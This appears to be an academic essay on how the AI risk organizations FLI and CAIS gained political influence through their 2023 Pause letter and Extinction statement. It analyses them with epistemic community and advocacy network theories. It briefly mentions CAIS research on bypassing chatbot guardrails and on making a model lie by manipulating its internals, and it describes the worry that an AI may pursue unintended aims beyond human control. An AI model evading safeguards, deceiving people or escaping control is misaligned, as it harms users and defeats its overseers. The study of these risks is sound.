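# Epistemic communities, advocacy networks and functional actors: three models of the influence of AI risk organizations

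## The organizations, their funders and the two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) are American nonprofits that work to reduce the danger of very large harm from artificial intelligence. In the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was still new to the public, each published a short warning and collected signatures for it. In its Pause letter, FLI asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In its one-sentence Extinction statement, CAIS placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Political leaders took up the warnings within months.

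International relations, the branch of political science that studies dealings between states and across borders, offers three models of how groups without votes, armies or public office affect what governments do. Applied to FLI and CAIS, one focuses on what their experts knew, another on how they campaigned, and the third on how they affected governments' decisions to treat AI as a security threat.

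### The two organizations

FLI dates from 2014. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Fortune, 2023). In 2023 Tegmark was its president and Anthony Aguirre its executive director. Besides work on AI, the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists research grants on the effects of nuclear war and advice to the government of Costa Rica on a conference about autonomous weapons.

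The report names 21 staff. Judging by job titles, about two thirds worked on policy or communications, and only one, Richard Mallah, had AI safety in his title. FLI supported research mainly by funding other people's work. Of the $16.3 million it spent in 2023, about 61 percent went to grantmaking, 20 percent to education and outreach, and 13 percent to policy work, including lobbying. Most of the AI grants went to small research groups, think tanks and university centers. Recipients included the Alignment Research Center, which was building tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and CAIS, which received $22,000.

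CAIS is much younger and had existed for about thirteen months when it published its statement. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a nonprofit database entry, gives April 2022 as CAIS's starting date and lists five employees and about $0.8 million of spending for its first year. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directs CAIS, and Oliver Zhang is a co-founder. Since June 2026 it has also had a president, Devin Kim, hired from Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026).

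CAIS divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. Its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), gives examples of each. The research included a way to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other chatbots, and a way to make a model lie or tell the truth by manipulating its internals. For field-building, which means getting more people to work on the problem, CAIS gave around 200 users free computing power and hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months. Its advocacy consisted of press work and advice to governments. CAIS also has a separate lobbying arm, which took in about $0.7 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*.

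CAIS employed AI researchers, while FLI mostly funded AI research. CAIS therefore has the better claim to speak as a body of experts, though both organizations got most of their authority from the people who signed their statements.

### The donors and the ideas behind them

Musk gave the seed money for FLI's first program of research grants, soon after its founding. Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, made a much larger gift in 2021, and FLI's yearly contributions rose from under half a million dollars to about $670 million, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes Buterin as its largest donor by far and says that he has no role in its decisions. Tallinn, also a past donor, does have a role as one of its five directors. Fortune (2020) reported that he has also given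 to older groups in the field, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. CAIS received funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, which recommended about $4 million for its general support after an earlier grant in November 2022.

Open Philanthropy's grant notice describes the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) as working to reduce existential risks. The center's own *About us* page uses the phrase "societal-scale risks", which is wider and sounds less alarming. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the usual worry is that people will build a system more capable than themselves, that it will pursue aims nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop it.

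Much of the concern with existential risk, and some of the money, came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. They trace the worry about AI further back, to a small institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's center at Oxford. In their account, concern about extreme AI risk grew as an elite-led project with close ties to major donors and the founders of AI companies, whereas campaigners on climate or animal welfare framed their causes as social problems early on.

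Many scholars reject the premise. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. They want regulators to examine how companies are now building AI into society.

### The Pause letter

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

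The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also called for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

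FLI deliberately limited its demand. It did not ask for an end to AI research or for companies to withdraw products already on the market, and it thought the demand would affect only a very small number of developers. "More powerful than GPT-4" was vague because there was no agreed measure of power. FLI suggested measuring it by the amount of computation used in a training run.

The letter's reasons ranged from propaganda and job losses to the prospect of nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the text. Someone worried only about disinformation could sign it. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Within days, FLI counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among them.

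### The Extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

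CAIS said in the preamble that it wanted to make it easier for people to voice their most serious worries about AI, and to create common knowledge, so that each expert with such worries would see how many others shared them. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of release, described the aim as moving AI extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public. Hendrycks's reason, quoted in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, was that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

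Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were first on the list. The heads of three leading AI companies appeared soon after them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates signed, as did a member of the US Congress, professors from Chinese universities and a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. No leader of Meta signed, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact and later put the total at 600.

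In the Pause letter, FLI demanded a specific action from particular companies, and by the autumn anyone could see whether they had taken it. In the Extinction statement, CAIS ranked a risk, which made it hard to show that a company had failed to comply. This probably explains much about who signed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran companies of the kind FLI had asked to stop, and they could sign CAIS's statement without stopping anything. The vagueness also drew suspicion. The Los Angeles Times also asked, in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

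### Five steps of influence

CAIS claimed at the end of 2023 that its statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. Part of its evidence was that the White House press secretary had answered a question about the statement with a general remark about managing the risks of AI. This shows that the statement had reached the White House briefing room, but not that it had changed anyone's thinking in the White House. In ordinary speech, "influence" can mean either getting attention or changing minds, and a five-step scale distinguishes the two.

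| Step | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | The press, the public or officials notice the warning | Coverage, signatures, questions to a minister |
| 2. Wording | Officials adopt the organization's terms or claims | Speeches, communiqués and bills that repeat them |
| 3. Access and appointments | Officials consult the organization's people or give them posts | Invitations, advisory roles, seats on official bodies |
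| 4. Decisions | A government or company does something it would not otherwise have done | A rule, a budget or a halt, with a traceable link to the organization |
| 5. Lasting institutions | A body, law or routine keeps working after attention has moved on | Staff, money and powers that survive a change of government |

An organization can skip a step. Officials may consult an expert whose language they never use, and Tegmark's invitation to a US Senate forum in October 2023 (step three) does not show whether any senator had adopted FLI's wording. Steps lower in the table also require stronger evidence. An organization may ask for a decision and later get it without having influenced it, because officials may have had the same idea on their own or taken it from someone else.

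A signature count belongs on the first step, and even there it is a rough measure. Fortune reported over 1,100 names on the Pause letter on 29 March. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported more than 30,000. FLI's annual report gives over 33,000, while the counter on the letter's own page now shows 31,810. Some of the early names were false, because the letter leaked on social media before FLI was ready and pranksters added people who had never seen it. FLI also conceded that not all the genuine signatories fully agreed with the text. Even if every name were real and every signatory fully agreed, the total would measure only what the signatories thought, whereas influence concerns what others did as a result. FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has over 134,000 signatures, but that number alone doesn't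 show whether any government has moved toward a ban.

Press mentions have the same weakness. FLI counted more than 1,300 articles that mentioned it over about six months, but this total does not show how many were hostile or whether any official read them.

### The puzzle

The labs did not pause, so the Pause letter's main demand went unmet. The law professor Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged that the letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow AI's momentum. Yet in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated CAIS's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues record. Two months later, Tegmark was one of about a hundred people at the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety. Within months, an organization with 21 listed staff and another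 barely a year old had reached the second and third steps, which most nonprofits never manage on any subject. Why did they get there so quickly, and why were wording and access so much easier to win than the decision FLI had asked for?

In Peter Haas's model of epistemic communities, governments that do not understand a technical danger turn to a network of recognized experts who agree about its causes and about what to do. In Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's model of transnational advocacy networks, people who share a cause pass information and symbols across borders and put pressure on officials until they respond. The third model comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars whose main theory, securitization, holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone declares it a threat to survival and an audience accepts the claim. The functional actor, a minor category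 in that theory, strongly affects security decisions but is neither the thing under threat nor the one who calls for its protection. On this model, FLI and CAIS mattered because they affected how governments treated the threat, but CAIS's public warning of extinction looks much like a call for protection, so the label may not fit.

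## Epistemic communities: influence through expert knowledge

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, argued that leaders turn to experts when they are unsure what their government's interests are. The experts' description of the problem then affects both what governments want and how they pursue it. Many theories of international politics, by contrast, assume that governments already know their interests. Haas's examples of problems that create this uncertainty included threats to the invisible ozone layer and strategies for averting a nuclear war that nobody had fought.

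Haas thought governments had come to depend on experts because so much of government work had become technical. The number of independent countries doubled from 70 around 1950 to 140 by 1975, and the average number of ministries in each rose from roughly 12 to nearly 18. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Ministers could rarely judge the science for themselves. By one count that Haas cites, fewer than one in ten ministers who served between 1945 and 1981 were specialists.

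### Who belongs to an epistemic community

"Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some field and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" about it. The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

- Principled beliefs, the values that give members a reason to act.
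- Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which members work out what different policies would do.
- Tests of validity, the standards by which members judge evidence in their own field.
- A policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at the problem in the belief that people will be better off as a result.

In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists believed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. They could check this with methods that other atmospheric scientists accepted, they thought the damage mattered, and they wanted governments to restrict the gases. Haas points out that even scientists employed by an affected company stuck to their findings, against the company's immediate economic needs. Several signatories of the Extinction statement also worked for companies with a commercial stake in AI, and on Haas's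 account this alone would not disqualify them from belonging to an epistemic community.

Members of an epistemic community set their own tests of validity, which outsiders may be unable to apply. Haas studied whether governments accept a community's advice, not whether the advice is correct. His model could therefore explain the influence of experts who warn of extinction from AI even if they are wrong. Being right would not by itself make these experts an epistemic community.

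Haas separates epistemic communities from other groups by what their members have in common.

| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Body of knowledge | Policy interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Common |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Common |
| Discipline or profession | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not common |
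| Legislature or government agency | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not common |

Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but not a political purpose. A school within economics, such as the Keynesians, can be an epistemic community. Government agencies employ many experts, but Haas thought the agencies worked largely to protect their missions and budgets.

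Interest groups are harder to tell apart from epistemic communities, since both want something from governments. In negotiations over whaling, for instance, whale scientists worked alongside whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. Haas distinguishes the two by how they would respond to contrary evidence. Experts would withdraw from the debate if their causal beliefs no longer fitted the facts, whereas an interest group would carry on.

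FLI and CAIS would struggle to pass this test as organizations. Their public purpose depends on there being a serious danger, their staff and donors already assume there is one, and most of FLI's staff were not researchers. The researchers who signed the two statements are better candidates for an epistemic community, with FLI and CAIS as their organizers. Hinton or Bengio, for example, would still be an eminent computer scientist if he changed his mind about the risk of extinction.

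*Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop 2011), a survey of this research, found 638 works that cite Haas's article but few that check a group against his four elements. Most use the term "epistemic community" for any group of experts who advise on policy. FLI and CAIS easily fit that loose definition, but it does not explain why anyone listened to them.

### From uncertainty to institutions

In Haas's causal sequence, uncertainty leads to interpretation, which leads to institutionalization. Leaders are at first uncertain how something works or what their choices would lead to. To reduce this uncertainty, they need an explanation of a physical or social process and the likely effects of intervening in it, which is different from the information a spy can provide about a rival's intentions.

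Leaders often don't ask an epistemic community for help until a crisis interrupts their habits. A crisis also makes ordinary political calculation harder, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in power. Experts sometimes cause the shock, when news of a finding alarms both the public and officials. ChatGPT's release fits the description of a shock that interrupts habits, and the two statements of 2023 look somewhat like a shock caused by experts.

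Experts then interpret the problem. They explain causes, trace how one problem affects another, and help leaders see where their country's interests lie. They may also draft policies and rule out options they believe would not work. In Haas's account, some leaders consult experts to get backing for a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails, and others use uncertain estimates as a reason to wait. He thought that experts brought in as cover could still move policy toward their own aims.

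The Extinction statement contains very little interpretation in this sense. CAIS's one sentence doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or what any particular policy would do about it. It was newsworthy because of who signed it. A minister could reasonably have concluded that the subject deserved attention, but would have had to ask someone what to do. If Haas's model explains what followed, it must do so through the advice officials later received and who gave it.

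Institutionalization happens when members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Their understanding of the problem becomes part of routine work there, and officials pass it on to other governments. On the five-step scale of influence, this would turn access (step three) into decisions and lasting institutions (steps four and five).

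Haas sets a demanding standard for proving all this. Researchers should identify a community's members, establish their beliefs from early publications and testimony, and trace what they did and whom they persuaded. They should also identify the outcomes that the experts' influence prevented, and compare governments that had access to the community with governments that did not. Evidence that a friendly speech followed two open letters falls well short of this standard.

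### The arms control experts and the 1972 treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Limiting defenses seems unreasonable without a theory of how nuclear rivals behave. American strategists reasoned that a country with strong defenses might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through them.

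Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty to an American epistemic community of scientists and strategists. Leaders had no experience of a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so they based their expectations on the experts' causal theories and abstract models. This makes the case unusually similar to that of human extinction from AI, which also has no past event to study.

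In Adler's account, the experts first worked out what arms control was for and how it might make war less likely. The American government then selected their ideas over those of rival thinkers as the basis for its negotiations with the Soviets. Adler stresses that the ideas reached the treaty because a powerful government chose them, not on their merit alone.

According to extracts from Adler's article in a blog post, *Adler* (2008), the experts also produced a coherent negotiating agenda and helped think through American bargaining positions. They formulated rules, proposed ways to verify compliance, and suggested post-treaty reviews and conditions for withdrawal. Many worked as full partners of politicians, officials and military officers. They also carried arms control ideas to the Soviet Union, so that the Soviet side entered the negotiations with some of the same concepts, which the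 treaty then made binding.

However, Cross (2013) mentions in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the American government had initially selected this community. If leaders pick experts who already tend to agree with them, some of the influence that researchers credit to the experts belongs to the leaders. Dunlop finds the same pattern elsewhere. For example, European leaders who already wanted a monetary union appointed a committee of monetary experts to work out how to achieve it. The American government did not create FLI or CAIS, but it could still choose which AI experts to invite.

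Adler also found that the arms control community was a collection of factions that disagreed with one another but had common ground against various intellectual and policy rivals. This makes it considerably easier for AI researchers to qualify as an epistemic community. Those who fear that a system will escape human control and those who fear that terrorists will misuse one could belong to the same community, provided that they share enough of a causal account to make the same recommendations. However, the arms controllers agreed on enough to support draft rules, methods of verification and terms of withdrawal, which is much more than agreeing that preventing extinction from AI deserves priority.

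People close to the AI risk organizations have also noticed the resemblance. A link post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which borrows Adler's title, *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends his article and describes the arms control experts as similar in many ways to effective altruists. The two groups are similar in their early theorizing. By the time of the treaty, however, the arms controllers had worked closely with officials for years, whereas CAIS was still new in the spring of 2023.

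### Cross's revision

Critics had found several weak points in the model by the time Cross reviewed it. Some thought Haas's followers exaggerated how easily experts reach decision makers. Ronald Krebs suspected that experts might be serving their own careers or their country's strategic interests. He also doubted that leaders consult them on basic political questions, as opposed to technical details. James Sebenius argued that experts have to bargain and build coalitions like everyone else.

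Cross responded by treating epistemic communities as stronger or weaker, whereas earlier scholars had asked only whether one existed. Her main hypothesis is that more cohesive communities have more influence. She measures cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. For example, when senior military officials in the European Union receive instructions from their capitals that go against their group's consensus, they often skip the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out.

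She also doubted that experts need a crisis to have influence. Uncertainty is normal in international affairs, she argued, so epistemic communities are probably active most of the time. A group that wants to be heard in a crisis may have to establish itself beforehand. FLI had done so through almost a decade of conferences and open letters, while CAIS had not and relied on the standing of Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories.

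Cross also lists five conditions under which experts are more persuasive. The underlying findings belong to other scholars, and Cross condensed them from a summary by Anthony Zito. Experts do better when:

- the issue is uncertain and politically prominent;
- they can reach the top decision makers and anticipate what other players will do;
- they arrive early, while the terms of the debate are still open, or work on technical questions;
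- their coalition has high professional standing and is more united than its rivals;
- the field has respected numbers, deals with natural systems more than social ones, and suits the norms of existing institutions.

These five conditions come from studies of quite different subjects, many of them about the European Union, and nobody has worked out how much each one matters. They are useful as a checklist, but the number of conditions a group meets is not a measure of its chance of success.

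### The case for AI

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the checklist to AI three years before the two statements. Its evidence covers 2013 to 2019 and features FLI prominently as a coordinator of international open letters. A January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to a letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which over 8,000 people signed. Several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, and more than a dozen other groups then issued their own principles. Another letter, signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, opposed autonomous weapons, which choose and kill targets without human control.

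Governments responded to some of this activity. The parties to a UN weapons convention agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI. Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, strongly indicated that future regulation would build on their work. Belfield judged that the AI community met most of the five conditions and estimated how long each would last.

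| Condition | The AI community in 2020, according to Belfield | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, prominent issue | Yes: AI's effects were new, complex and politically prominent | Novelty fades, complexity remains |
| Access | Yes, in both companies and governments | Likely to continue |
| Early or technical stage | Yes: the community helped set the terms of debate from 2015 | The terms harden and politics enters, though new breakthroughs may raise new problems |
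| United, credible coalition | Fairly united, with high professional standing | Standing holds, unity is uncertain |
| Numbers and institutional fit | Mostly: data existed on bias and machine errors, but not on the human cost of autonomous weapons | Data improve |

Belfield's overall forecast was that the window of influence "may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close". He suggested that jumps in capability, for example in language models, would keep posing new policy problems. ChatGPT was such a jump. In early 2023 governments again faced a prominent subject that they did not understand, and the terms of debate reopened. FLI had warned about AI for years, but officials now had a sudden reason to ask for advice. This explains the timing of FLI's and CAIS's success better than the wording of their statements does.

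Belfield's assessment should be treated with some caution. He worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was judging a community he belonged to. His "AI community" also includes campaigners and staff of nongovernmental organizations, whom Haas would class as interest groups unless they shared the experts' causal beliefs and tests of validity. Its members had very different concerns, from biased algorithms to autonomous weapons to the long-run safety of AI, so the successes he lists do not show that experts agreed about extinction.

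His second explanation for the same events is that AI workers were scarce and expensive to replace. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In 2018, after 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense, Google decided not to renew it. By this explanation, Google gave way because its employees would have been hard to replace, and it did not need to defer to their knowledge. But bargaining power over an employer does little to explain why a head of government would repeat a warning about extinction, so expertise remains the more plausible of his two explanations for how governments responded.

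Belfield was least sure about unity, which Cross considers central. Adler himself later called the original research program incomplete because it neglected practice, according to Faculti's *Epistemic communities of practice* (2023). *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, is the fullest study of such practices in AI safety. It examines online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions as sites where the field produces knowledge and gains members.

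In their account, these activities reinforce one another. Online forums and career advice bring people in and give them a common vocabulary. Forecasts of AI progress make the danger look near enough to work on, and safety research gives recruits something to do about it. Prizes attract newcomers to a question and let established members decide what counts as a good answer.

The AI risk network shows most of Cross's signs of cohesion. It selects and trains members through career advice and maintains a common culture through its forums, although Cross values meeting in person more. CAIS's field-building also fits. The forecasts and prizes come close to Haas's tests of validity, because members use them to sort good arguments from bad. The strongest case for calling the network an epistemic community is that it was already cohesive, well connected and equipped with its own standards when governments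 suddenly needed advice.

The study's title can mislead, however, because an epistemic culture is not the same as an epistemic community. The term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociology of science, where Karin Knorr Cetina used it to compare how physicists and molecular biologists arrive at what they call knowledge. Every research field has an epistemic culture, including fields that no government has ever consulted. Ahmed and co-authors also call AI safety an epistemic community, but the four sites they studied are all within the field, so they provide good evidence that its members form a cohesive group but weak evidence that officials changed policy because of them.

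A closed set of standards can reduce a community's influence. Haas requires expertise that society or its leaders recognize, and a forecast that impresses readers of a specialist forum may not impress a ministry's chief scientist. Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of whether the warnings had support outside the network.

### How long expert influence should last

Adler and Haas (1992) argue in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* that the influence of epistemic communities "persists mainly through the institutions that they help create". Haas adds that cooperation can continue in an institution even after the states that had the power to impose it have lost that power. The ABM Treaty remained in force for ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

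For FLI and CAIS, the model predicts that headlines and signatures will have little effect after a few years. Influence should last where people from the AI safety network took posts in administrations and international secretariats, or helped decide what a new body would measure and whom it would consult. That influence should survive a change of government because staff keep using the same tests and the same account of the danger. Where the network got only a speech or a summit invitation, its influence should fade as soon as leaders turn to something else. Haas expects an established group of advisers to stay until a later crisis casts doubt on its advice.

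Scholars disagree about how long experts stay influential. In a study of trade in services, William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis found that the experts' influence waned once governments had accepted their idea. Cross expects a cohesive community to last longer by moving on to new problems. Dunlop points out that ideas may go on affecting policy long after the experts have stopped being involved. If FLI and CAIS became less visible, it could therefore be because they had failed or because officials had absorbed their ideas. One could tell which only from the content of rules and routines.

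Politics can limit experts' influence on policy. In the special issue that Haas introduced, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the postwar economic order, and Haas concluded from his work that expert agreement shaped policy only in areas away from political conflict. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on the arms control network after the Cold War, records that many of the joint nuclear programs that the United States and Russia began in the 1990s eventually faltered, and that observers often blamed high-level politics. The equivalent for AI would be a party that made opposition to safety rules part of its identity. Experts could still hold their posts then, but their advice would have little effect.

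A split among the experts would do similar damage. Haas observed that when evidence is ambiguous and specialists are divided, governments tend to decide on political grounds. Dunlop cites Jeremy Youde's work on AIDS policy in South Africa, where a rival group of experts explained the disease in a fundamentally different way and proposed radically different policies. Leaders who dislike one group's advice can then follow the other's and still claim to be listening to experts.

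## Transnational advocacy networks: influence through campaigning

Campaigners can influence a government that already knows the facts and would rather ignore them. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink explained how in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. The groups behind these campaigns had little money and no formal power, yet some got governments and the World Bank to change their behavior.

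Transnational advocacy networks ran many such campaigns in the 1990s. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* reports that nongovernmental organizations persuaded states to sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines, and changed policy at the World Bank.

### Who belongs to a network

Keck and Sikkink define a transnational advocacy network as the actors who work internationally on an issue and are linked by shared values, a common discourse and "dense exchanges of information and services". A common discourse means that members describe the problem in the same terms. The services include money, training and introductions to officials.

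Research and advocacy organizations usually lead transnational advocacy networks. Members can also include local movements, foundations, journalists, churches, trade unions, intellectuals, and parts of governments or international organizations. A sympathetic legislator can therefore belong to a network that is trying to influence the rest of the legislature. FLI and CAIS easily fit this definition, as do their donors, the academics who signed their statements, and the member of Congress who signed the CAIS statement.

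Keck and Sikkink sort cross-border networks by what mainly motivates them. Companies and banks have instrumental goals, such as profit. Scientists in an epistemic community share causal ideas, and members of an advocacy network share principled ideas about right and wrong. These motives overlap, because Haas's experts also have values and campaigners also have theories about causes. Campaigners would also fail Haas's test of contrary evidence, since someone who campaigns against torture would not stop on learning that it sometimes yields accurate information.

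The two statements of 2023 attracted both people who feared only loss of control and people who believed that private companies have no right to risk everybody's lives. If researchers found a reliable way to control very capable AI, the first group's concern would be resolved, but the second group would still object the next time a company took such a risk. The lists of names do not show how many signatories held each view, so the same people could belong to an epistemic community and an advocacy network at once.

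### The boomerang pattern and the four tactics

Keck and Sikkink's best-known idea is the boomerang pattern. When a government will not listen to its own activists, they send information to allies abroad. The allies persuade their own governments, or an international organization, to put pressure on the first government.

Argentina is one of their main cases. After the coup of March 1976, the military government secretly abducted and killed thousands of people, and families who went to the courts learned nothing. Relatives and local human rights groups passed testimony to organizations abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission that November and published a report the next year naming people who had disappeared. The US Congress then voted to end military aid, and in 1978 the Carter administration held up export financing for a hydroelectric project. To get the money released, the junta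 agreed to admit investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, who came in 1979. By then far fewer people were disappearing.

Keck and Sikkink contrast this with Mexico in 1968, when soldiers shot student protesters in the capital shortly before the Olympic Games and foreign governments hardly reacted. No human rights network existed then that could gather the evidence and take it abroad. The comparison supports their argument but does not settle it, because by 1978 the Argentine junta had killed or imprisoned most of its armed opponents, which would have reduced the number of abductions anyway.

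Networks use four tactics, often several at once.

| Tactic | What campaigners do | An example from Keck and Sikkink |
|---|---|---|
| Information politics | Quickly move credible, usable information to where it will have most effect | Testimony from Argentine families reaches Amnesty and the US Congress |
| Symbolic politics | Use events, people or stories to make a distant problem understandable | The Chilean coup of 1973 becomes a symbol that draws people into human rights work |
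| Leverage politics | Get a powerful actor to apply pressure that the network cannot apply itself | Washington withholds aid and loans |
| Accountability politics | Hold governments to principles they have already endorsed | Soviet dissidents cite the human rights promises in the Helsinki Accords of 1975 |

Leverage can be material, as with the aid to Argentina, or moral, when campaigners shame a government in front of others whose opinion it values. Both kinds require a vulnerable target, so a government that needs no loans and does not care about its reputation can ignore a network for years.

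A successful network passes through five stages. It gets an issue onto the agenda, then changes how governments talk about it, then their procedures, then their stated policies and finally their behavior. This is close to the five-step scale of influence that runs from attention to lasting institutions, but Keck and Sikkink give wording (step two) a value that it lacks in Haas's model. Once a government has endorsed a principle, even insincerely, campaigners can quote that endorsement against it. Von der Leyen gave up almost nothing by repeating the extinction warning to the European Parliament, which helps to explain why wording was easier to win than a pause. On Keck and Sikkink's account, campaigners next had to make it damaging for politicians to go back on such words.

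### Which causes attract a campaign

According to Keck and Sikkink, the issues that best suit advocacy networks are bodily harm to vulnerable people and the denial of legal equality, as under apartheid. Bodily harm is especially suitable when a short, clear causal chain leads to whoever is responsible.

Extinction would be bodily harm on the largest possible scale, but in other ways it is a poor fit for this kind of campaigning. There are no victims yet to testify. The causal chain runs through systems that nobody has built, and the engineers who might build them intend no harm. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns do better against the deliberate acts of identifiable people than against problems with diffuse causes. FLI addressed the Pause letter to the labs and named something they should stop doing, which shortened the causal chain considerably, whereas CAIS blamed nobody in the Extinction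 statement.

The available evidence on public opinion mostly bears this out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the Pause letter, the Extinction statement and the first AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides after conversations with chatbots. Those stories involved a vulnerable person, bodily harm and a company to hold responsible, which are the elements Keck and Sikkink look for.

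Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Nuclear war also threatened extinction, but they argue that it produced mass campaigns because two cities had been destroyed and millions of people remembered the bombing of others in the Second World War. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want a public campaign on AI, so they have a stake in finding a message that works. The result is still awkward for people in the AI safety community, most of whom were first moved by the argument that performed worst.

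Some lawyers have tried to connect extinction to legal equality. For *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the law professor John Bliss interviewed 53 people and observed the work of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that studies how law can protect the long-term future. He calls the legal professionals in this movement "existential advocates". They see themselves as representing future generations, who cannot vote or sue. On this view, extinction is an injustice to people who have no voice in today's law, which makes it more like the causes that advocacy networks have won before.

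The recasting has practical limits. One of the people Bliss interviewed said that lawmakers often ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". People who do not exist yet also cannot correct the advocates who speak for them. Bliss treats this as one of the two main problems these advocates face. The other is how to have any effect on something so large and uncertain.

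### Gatekeepers and the campaign against killer robots

A suitable issue may still go years without a campaign. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why campaigners had won bans on some weapons while ignoring at least as many comparable ones. Carpenter found that the decisions of a network's best-connected organizations, which scholars call gatekeepers, were an important part of the answer. Smaller groups, donors and journalists treat an issue as serious if a gatekeeper adopts it, but if the gatekeeper declines, the people who first raised the issue may make no progress.

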